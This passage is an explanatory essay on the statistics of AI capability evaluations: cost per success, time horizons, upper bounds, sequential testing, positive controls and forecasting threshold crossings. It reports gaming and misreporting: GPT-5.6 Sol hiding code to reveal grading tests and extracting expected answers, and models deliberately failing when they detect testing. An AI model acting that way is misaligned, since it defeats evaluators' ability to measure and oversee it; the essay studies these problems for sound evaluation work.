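Irregular builds hacking challenges for AI models. Its paper *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the cost per success alongside the success rate, and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. In one challenge, a leading model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. In another, the same model had to spread through a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 a run, or about $965 per success. The encryption challenge looks harder by success rate, but a success there costs less than a quarter as much.

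The expected cost is an average, so an attacker may need a bigger budget to be confident of succeeding. On the encryption challenge, a 50% chance of success takes 41 attempts and about $156, while a 95% chance takes 175 attempts and about $667. But the attacker might also lower the cost, for example by stopping runs early. Successful runs of the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops once the model reaches its goal, while failed runs continue up to a limit of 1,000 steps. If every success had come before a run cost $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay no more than about $240 per success.

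Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can go after many targets, retry cheaply and suffer little when they fail. It fits poorly when a skilled group attacks one well-guarded system, where a failure may alert the defenders and close off the route. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack in this way. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

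With Irregular's 4.16% success rate and no risk of detection, an attacker with enough time and money will eventually succeed. If the risk of detection, d, is 10%, the chance of eventual success falls to 30%, and if d is 50%, it falls to 8%. The better model on task 4 also depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. Q is more useful against a thousand careless companies because each success costs half as much as with P, but someone with a single chance at one target would prefer P, which succeeds 30% of the time rather than 20%.

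Irregular notes that because prices change, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. A developer that compares expected cost with a threshold therefore has to recalculate it for models it has already cleared. Recalculating is easier if evaluators report the amount of text the model processed as well as the dollar cost. Evaluators can't calculate an expected cost for a task the model never solved. In that case, Irregular wants them to state what they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence of inability than a failure after $2.

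Cost can also matter for thresholds on AI research. Anthropic's threshold refers to replacing its research staff at a cost within a factor of five. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human workers achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the AI model achieves more than the humans do, and with a larger one it achieves less. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model faster, and estimated horizons from $0 to $3,300 for six AI models.

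### Tasks that an average hides

METR's protocol reduces the influence of the task mix by grouping tasks by how long they take a human. The first level covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks up to four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get L. The score is 4^L minutes. Adding easy tasks no longer raises the score, because each level has the same weight however many tasks it contains.

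A single score can still mislead, as METR illustrated with several hypothetical patterns of success. One AI model succeeds at 70% or more of the tasks at every level up to 16 hours and at none beyond that. Its L is 4.47, which gives a score of 8.2 hours. Another succeeds at only 40% of the tasks of 4 to 16 hours, but also at 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones. Its L is 3.7, which gives a score of 2.8 hours. If the threshold were 4 hours, only the first model would cross it, even though the second can do some tasks that take a month.

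But METR's month-long tasks include finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. If the threshold is about attacks like that, the model that scored 2.8 hours is the dangerous one. METR says evaluators should treat such an odd pattern as a warning and assume the overall score is misleading.

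Scoring each model by the hardest task it completed would have put these two models in the right order. METR rejects this score as a summary because it is much noisier than an average and a model may have memorised the solution to one task. The score also tends to rise with the number of attempts and hard tasks, even if the model stays the same. A surprising success is still worth investigating. The evaluator can read the record of the run to see how the model succeeded, then try several new tasks that need the same skill.

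When a threat requires several skills at once, the lowest success rate may matter most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models to users. For a threshold about replacing a whole research staff, the 25% matters more than the 79%. A model can also rank near the top overall and still fall short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from Epoch's work, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's general capability index.

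### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known summary of this kind is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR fits one curve for each model, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and reads off where it crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. If t is the length of a task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

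chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

If h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the success curve, the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), so a shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply that b is about 0.8. As a rough extrapolation, the same curve would give about half a minute at 99% and 34 hours at 10%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on any faulty tasks.

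A threshold of "tasks that take a day" means little without a success rate. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If the threshold is an eight-hour working day, the model exceeds it at a 50% success rate but not at 80%.

Two models can also rank differently on the 50% and 80% horizons. In the figures tdo quotes, Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But before GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record 80% horizon of 20 minutes, so Grok 4's must have been shorter. The gaps are small enough to be noise.

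Equal increases in a model's time horizon need not reflect equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold in the 2-to-30-minute range would be a poor choice because a slight improvement in ability could move a model from well below it to well above it.

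The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are more than 30 times as long. The comparison is loose because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's own staff already know the project and work faster. But if a threshold concerns research inside a developer, success on the developer's own tasks is closer to what it describes.

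### How should cheating count?

METR (2026) found a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

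| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

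Counting the cheating attempts as failures means assuming that Sol could have solved none of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes means assuming that it could have solved them all. It could probably have solved some but not all of them, and the best way to find out how many would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. The right score also depends on the threat. If the threshold is about automating research, failure is a reasonable mark, because a model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research. If the threshold is about hacking, breaking into the grading system is evidence of that skill.

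METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to measure an AI model's ability precisely, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. A test is saturated when the model solves nearly everything in it. The score then shows that the model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is.

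METR's tasks were close to that point by early 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had become very hard to tell capability levels apart in that range. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

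Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of 24 hours, and two AI models have true horizons of 20 and 30 hours. If their curves are as steep as GPT-5's, the first should succeed at 16-hour tasks 55% of the time and the second 62% of the time. On five such tasks, they would average 2.7 and 3.1 successes, a difference too small to justify putting them on opposite sides of the threshold. The shorter tasks add little information because both models solve most of them. Saturation would not matter if the threshold were one hour, since both models are clearly past that.

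METR's newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated 20 November 2026, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review.

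Longer tasks should extend the test's range, but METR has to estimate how long they would take a human, and Cotra notes that such estimates are often guesses. For the open-ended tasks, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon based on coding would miss this weakness. Someone worried about fully automated research should consider that result separately from the coding tasks, where progress remains exponential.

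### Choosing a score from the threat

The evaluator should start with the harm that the threshold describes and work out which tasks someone would have to complete to cause it, how many attempts they would get, and what they would lose if an attempt failed. The evaluator should then use the score that rises when that harm becomes easier to cause.

| What the threshold describes | Score to compare with it |
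|---|---|
| Attacks on many targets, with cheap retries | Expected cost per success on the relevant tasks, compared with what attackers can spend |
| An attack on one guarded target | Success rate within the few attempts possible before detection |
| A harm that needs one recognisable success | Chance of at least one success in k attempts, with k based on the attacker's resources |
| A long series of steps with little chance to recover from errors | Success rate on the whole series, or a time horizon at 80% or higher |
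| Replacement of a whole staff | Success rate on the weakest essential skill, at an affordable cost |

If a threshold covers more than one of these threats, each threat needs its own score, and an AI model crosses the threshold if any one of those scores does. The developer has to decide the number of attempts, the success level and how to treat cheating before the test begins. If it waits for the results, it can choose the average for a model like Q and 20 attempts for a model like P, so that both fall below the threshold.

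## How much evidence shows that an AI model is below the threshold?

Even with the right score, a dangerous AI model can fall below the threshold by luck. Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and never succeeds. If its real success rate were 9.5%, it would still fail all 30 attempts 5% of the time. Statisticians call 9.5% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate 30 straight failures would be even less likely. For n failures in a row,

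upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Ten failures give an upper bound of 26%, 100 give 3% and 300 give 1%.

After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate, √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), gives zero, as if the evaluator knew that the model could never succeed. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a statistics talk, criticises a 2024 paper from Anthropic on error bars for relying on formulas like this one, which need large samples. With small samples, an evaluator should calculate the exact probabilities instead.

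A few successes leave just as much doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that its simulated 32-step network attack, mentioned earlier, would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a newer version of the model and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6.

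Those intervals overlap widely, and a direct comparison of the two versions of Mythos Preview is also inconclusive. If both versions were equally capable and completed nine attacks between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

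Ten attempts per model are too few to show that two models are nearly equal or that one is better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) nevertheless included such a comparison in its evidence that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly equal, citing an earlier count of 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview.

AISI gets more information from its ten runs by also counting the steps completed in each. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but a model that regularly gets halfway poses a different risk from one that stops at the second step.

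### Assuming that the model is above the threshold

Researchers usually assume that an effect is absent until the data show otherwise. With a dangerous capability, that habit favours small tests, which rarely show anything. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is below the threshold should start from the opposite assumption and give it up only when the data make it hard to believe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, set this up as a one-sided test. Let p₀ be the success rate at the threshold. After k successes in n independent attempts, the evaluator concludes "below" only if

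P(k or fewer successes in n attempts, if the true rate is p₀) ≤ 5%.

Suppose p₀ is 10%. The table gives three versions of the test. The last three columns show how often each version would clear a model, depending on the model's true success rate.

| Attempts | Most successes allowed | True rate 10% | True rate 5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
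| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 59% | 98% |

All three versions would wrongly clear a model at the threshold less than 5% of the time. They differ in power, which is the chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. With 29 attempts, a model with a true rate of 2% is not cleared 44% of the time. This gives a developer a reason to pay for the larger test, whereas the usual assumption would give it a reason to choose a smaller one.

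A test can also be too small to clear any model. A model with a 1% success rate has a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row, so 30 failures can't establish that the rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models in those evaluations may well be safe, but the published tests don't show that they are.

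AISI's ten attempts would be enough to conclude that a model is below some thresholds. If the threshold were a 50% completion rate, the evaluator could conclude this about a model that completed the attack at most once. Three completions would be too many, because a model with a completion rate of exactly 50% would have three or fewer 17% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to trials in which people attempt a task with and without an AI model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them and then check whether the data rule it out. Suppose that effect is 5 points, and a trial measures an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 2. The trial hasn't ruled out an effect of 5 points, because the 95% upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 2, or about 5.3. It would therefore be careless to report that the AI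 model made no difference just because the measured effect isn't statistically significant.

Testing for several capabilities raises the chance of at least one wrong verdict. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and the evaluator tests each independently at the 5% level, the evaluator has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a threshold of 10%, the evaluator would then need 51 failures and no successes for each capability, instead of 29.

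Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a less strict one, while Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. The two positions are compatible because the correction makes the starting assumption harder to reject. A model becomes harder to call safe if the evaluator assumes it is dangerous, but harder to call dangerous if researchers assume it has no effect.

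### Stopping early

Attempts at long tasks are expensive, so evaluators would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they repeat the ordinary test as they go and stop at the first pass, they are more likely to clear a model wrongly. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 10%, and the evaluator checks after 29, 46 and 61 attempts, using the correct limit each time (0, 1 and 2 successes). The chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 5% with a single check to 9%.

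The sequential probability ratio test allows for continuous checking. The evaluator picks two rates to tell apart, say 10% for a dangerous model and 2% for a safe one, and after each attempt updates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(results so far, if the rate is 10%) / P(results so far, if the rate is 2%).

A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and a success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio falls below roughly 0.057 and raises an alarm if it exceeds roughly 7.9. These limits match the error rates of the 61-attempt test in the table, about 5% and 12%.

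A model that never succeeds is cleared after 34 attempts instead of 61. Each success adds about 19 to the number of failures needed for clearance, and two successes in the first 15 attempts set off the alarm. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The saving is smaller for models whose success rate lies between the two rates, because the ratio can take many attempts to reach either limit.

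### How strong is a clean result?

The 5% in these tests is only a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the standard of evidence from the cost ratio instead. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. If the evaluator sees no harmful result in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

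The closer Λ is to zero, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate. If r is the cost ratio and the prior odds are those of the elevated rate, then under the earlier rule for likelihood ratios the developer should go ahead only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (r × prior odds).

At a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Λ has to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 trials with no harmful results for an elevated rate of 1%, and 9,204 for 0.1%. The first two rows of the table apply the same formula to higher rates, also with even prior odds.

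| Elevated rate | Clean trials needed at a cost ratio of 10 | At a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 12 |
| 10% | 43 | 86 |
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |

The table shows that the rate affects the number of trials far more than the cost ratio does. Making a missed crossing ten times as costly doubles the number of trials, while making the event ten times as rare multiplies it by about ten. A lower prior probability of the elevated rate also reduces the number, from 915 to 478 if the evaluator sets that prior at 10%.

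Kaur's choice of half the rate as the acceptable level also affects how many trials are needed. If the alternative to a 1% rate of harmful results is a rate of zero, 459 trials are enough. Comparing two models takes many more. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one.

Kaur's paper is about how often an AI model gives harmful answers to hostile prompts, which is not quite the same as capability. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but refuse 99.9% of the time. Even very low rates of harmful answers matter because a public model receives so many prompts. The same mathematics applies to any capability threshold defined by a success rate in independent attempts, but the relevant rate is often much higher. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, 12 failures in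 a row meet the standard even at a cost ratio of 100. If an attacker can retry easily and needs only one success in a thousand, the bottom row applies, and few evaluators could run 9,204 attempts at a task that takes hours.

For rarer events, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger tests. If an elevated rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the model has it. Ruling out such a rate requires another kind of evidence.

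The significance of a single success depends on how the threshold is defined. If the threshold is a rate of harmful results, 520 trials should produce about five at an elevated rate of 1% and between two and three at an acceptable rate of 0.5%, so seeing just one is evidence for the acceptable rate. But if the threshold is whether a model can do something at all, one success that the evaluator can reproduce is almost enough to show that the model has reached it.

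Skilled testers can reach the same standard with far fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts who try everything they can think of would succeed with 90% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and three have a ratio of about 0.001. If the experts would also succeed with 85% of the models below the threshold, five failed campaigns only lower the ratio to 0.13. So a high success rate doesn't by itself make a good test. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different expert.

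### Models at the threshold

More trials make the estimate more precise, but they don't help with a model that sits exactly at the cutoff. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved this for factories that approve a production process when its measured quality reaches a fixed value. If the true value equals the cutoff, the chance of approval tends to 50% as the sample grows. More generally, for a typical estimate based on n measurements,

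chance of a verdict of "above" ≈ Φ(√n × (true value − cutoff)/σ),

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier and σ describes how much single measurements vary.

When the true value equals the cutoff, the expression in brackets is zero for any n, and Φ(0) is one half. Suppose the cutoff is a success rate of 50% and a model's true rate is 52%. The evaluator reaches the right verdict 66% of the time with 100 attempts, 79% with 400 and 98% with 2,500. If the true rate is 50.5%, even 2,500 attempts give the right verdict only 69% of the time. The range of true values for which the verdict is unreliable shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

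With a safety margin, the model that is as likely to be flagged as cleared is one below the threshold, where a mistake is a false alarm and does less harm. In the earlier example, where a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50, the standard error is 3 and the action limit is 46. A model with a true score of 50 then sets off an alarm 91% of the time, and one with a true score of 46 does so half the time. The one-sided test has the same effect, since it clears a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time.

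### Related tasks

These calculations treat every attempt as a separate piece of evidence, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

effective number of attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 attempts in a group and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 attempts are worth about 294 independent ones. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

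When attempts at the same task are highly correlated, repeating them adds almost no evidence. AISI's set of short hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even with tightly limited computing power. If a weaker model failed all six on every attempt, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks it can do would be 39%, whether it tried each task five times or five hundred, because the evaluator would still have results from only six tasks.

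AISI allows for this in its error bars by resampling at two levels. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then draws runs within each task in the same way and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times. The spread of the results reflects both the choice of tasks and the chance variation between runs. AISI warns elsewhere that analysts who ignore this two-level structure can overestimate or underestimate a model's capability.

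*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work in February 2026, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance on all similar questions. Evaluators can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by repeating the same questions, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because they might have drawn easier or harder questions. A clear difference between two AI models on a benchmark is therefore not necessarily good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

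A capability threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since real attackers won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's tasks. NIST suggests estimating it with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a random draw from a larger set. This approach often gave narrower error bars than simple averages when applied to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. But it also requires more assumptions, and an evaluator with six tasks is unlikely to be able to check them.

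Detailed guidance exists for simpler tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, tells evaluators to choose the number of test items with a power analysis, run several trials of each and report standard errors or intervals. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks with tools, to other documents, even though these tests have the fewest tasks and the most expensive attempts.

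Reports don't always include enough information to correct for related results. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times. The share of prompts that led to a harmful answer lies between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But a user receives a single answer, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer from the published figures.

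### Errors that more trials cannot cure

Let s be the chance that a test cannot reveal a capability that the model really has, for example because the prompting is too weak. For a model with a success rate of p when the test does work,

chance of no success in n attempts = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n.

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the likelihood ratio approaches s. Suppose s is 5%, p is 10%, and a model below the threshold would never succeed. The likelihood ratio is about 0.095 after 29 failures and 0.05 after a million. With even prior odds, a cost ratio of 10 requires a likelihood ratio of at most 0.1, so 29 failures are enough. A cost ratio of 100 requires at most 0.01, which no number of failures can reach. In that case, the evaluator would do better to spend money on lowering s than on more attempts.

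Better elicitation can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what an AI model can do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody can tell whether a better approach would have worked. They allow a partial exception for misuse, where the evaluator only has to be better than the attackers at getting results out of the model and may have advantages such as a version without safety training. Attackers who steal the model can catch up. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use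 abilities that no evaluator managed to find.

That is a good argument against treating a clean result as proof, but some clean results are still stronger evidence than others. An evaluator can, for instance, plot the success rate against the limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for each attempt. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each network attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its failures there are weak evidence of what it would fail to do with more. A curve that had levelled off well before the limit would be better evidence, at least for an attacker who uses similar tools.

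Elicitation can also overstate a capability if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks that count towards the result. The International Network recommends using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. With 100 tasks, that could leave 25, and if the model fails all of them, the upper bound on its success rate is 11%. Overstating a capability makes a mistaken verdict of "below" less likely, because failing tasks even after the evaluator has tuned the prompts on them is stronger evidence of inability.

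A model can also fail a proxy test for reasons other than lacking the dangerous capability. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching it. A month later the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulations can also overstate a model's ability, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

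Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate elsewhere unless the evaluator can link the two. In two well-known sets of harmful prompts, the prompts within each set were about three times as similar to one another as to real users' prompts. Kaur notes that those users were mostly ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the sets resemble real attacks.

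The number of tests needed to support a broad claim depends partly on how varied the conditions are. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove a version of this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* for models that must perform across several environments. In their result, the number of tests depends on a measure of how far apart the environments are.

A report can reach the right conclusion on evidence that is too weak to support it. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for a model's ability to automate research in any field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged the report's evidence too weak to establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on its later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

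An AI model that deliberately does badly is the hardest case. If it detects that it is being tested and decides to fail, that decision determines every attempt, so a thousand failures are no more evidence of inability than one. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network points out that the model may have noticed without saying so. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training a model on a task to reveal its real ability. They expect this to work when people can supply examples of success, as with known security holes, but not when the model has found methods that no human knows.

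### Positive controls

Evaluators can get some evidence about the value of s by running the whole evaluation on a reference AI model known to have the capability. Similarly, a chemist who tests water for lead also tests a sample known to contain lead, and distrusts the method if it finds none.

Suppose the evaluator's procedure detects the capability in 19 of 20 independent campaigns with the reference model. The 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 78%, so a model with the same capability should escape detection at most 22% of the time. Three failed campaigns with the new model would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. At even prior odds, that is low enough to judge the model below the threshold even if wrongly clearing a model is 100 times as bad as wrongly flagging one. This assumes that models below the threshold never succeed, which the evaluator can check with a negative control,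 a reference model known to lack the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

An outside evaluator may unknowingly test a degraded copy of a model, such as one that a hosting company has compressed to save money. To catch technical faults like this, the International Network recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

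Positive controls work only as far as the new model resembles the reference model. If the reference model performs as well as it can and the new model hides its ability, the control will make the test look more sensitive than it is. Researchers check misalignment tests in a similar way, by planting bad behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tests find it. Redwood Research argues in a post that current exercises of this kind don't strongly support the tests' reliability, which is a reason to be cautious about planted capabilities too.

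If no AI model has yet shown a capability, evaluators may have no reference model, and the first model to cross the threshold is the one they most need to catch. A model that has crossed the threshold can serve as a control for later ones, although it may be a poor one. AISI now has a model that can complete "Cooling Tower", but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. A new model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time. If its true rate were 7%, the low end of the interval for the reference model, it would fail ten times in a row about half the time.

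## Can forecasts warn of a crossing in time?

The tests described so far measure AI models that already exist. If stricter safeguards take six months to build and a developer starts only after a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to either shelve the model for six months or run it under safeguards meant for a weaker model. A forecast can prevent this, but only if it gives at least six months' warning. Evaluators therefore have to grade such forecasts on errors in the predicted crossing date as well as errors in the predicted scores.

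### From a score error to a date error

When a forecast score is too low, the real crossing comes earlier than the forecaster expected. For small errors,

error in the crossing date ≈ error in the score / slope of the trend.

A forecast that is 4 points too low puts the crossing 2 months too late if scores rise by 2 points a month, and 8 months too late if they rise by half a point a month. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, or 3.3 points a month. On that trend, an error of 4 points would shift the predicted crossing by about five weeks.

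Time horizons grow exponentially, so a forecast that is wrong by some factor misdates the crossing by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a forecast of half the true horizon would date the crossing seven months too late. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the same forecast would be 3.6 months late.

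When scores rise faster, a given score error matters less, but a safety margin also gives less warning. An alert set 12 points below the threshold gives six months' notice if scores rise 2 points a month, but only three months' notice if they rise 4 points a month. To keep six months' notice at the faster rate, the developer would have to set the alert 24 points below the threshold.

Forecasters can also get the slope wrong, and the resulting error grows with the distance to the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate a rise of 1.65 units would take three years, but the interval allows anywhere from 2.5 to 3.7 years. The slope may also change before models reach the threshold. Ho and colleagues tested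 a trend line drawn in September 2024, a date they chose as the worst case for such a forecast, and found that it would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the crossing date uncertain. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that brings the crossing forward by about six months.

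### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods of forecasting how well the best language models would do on benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it to a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single combination of benchmark results that best captures the differences between models.

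Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
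|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
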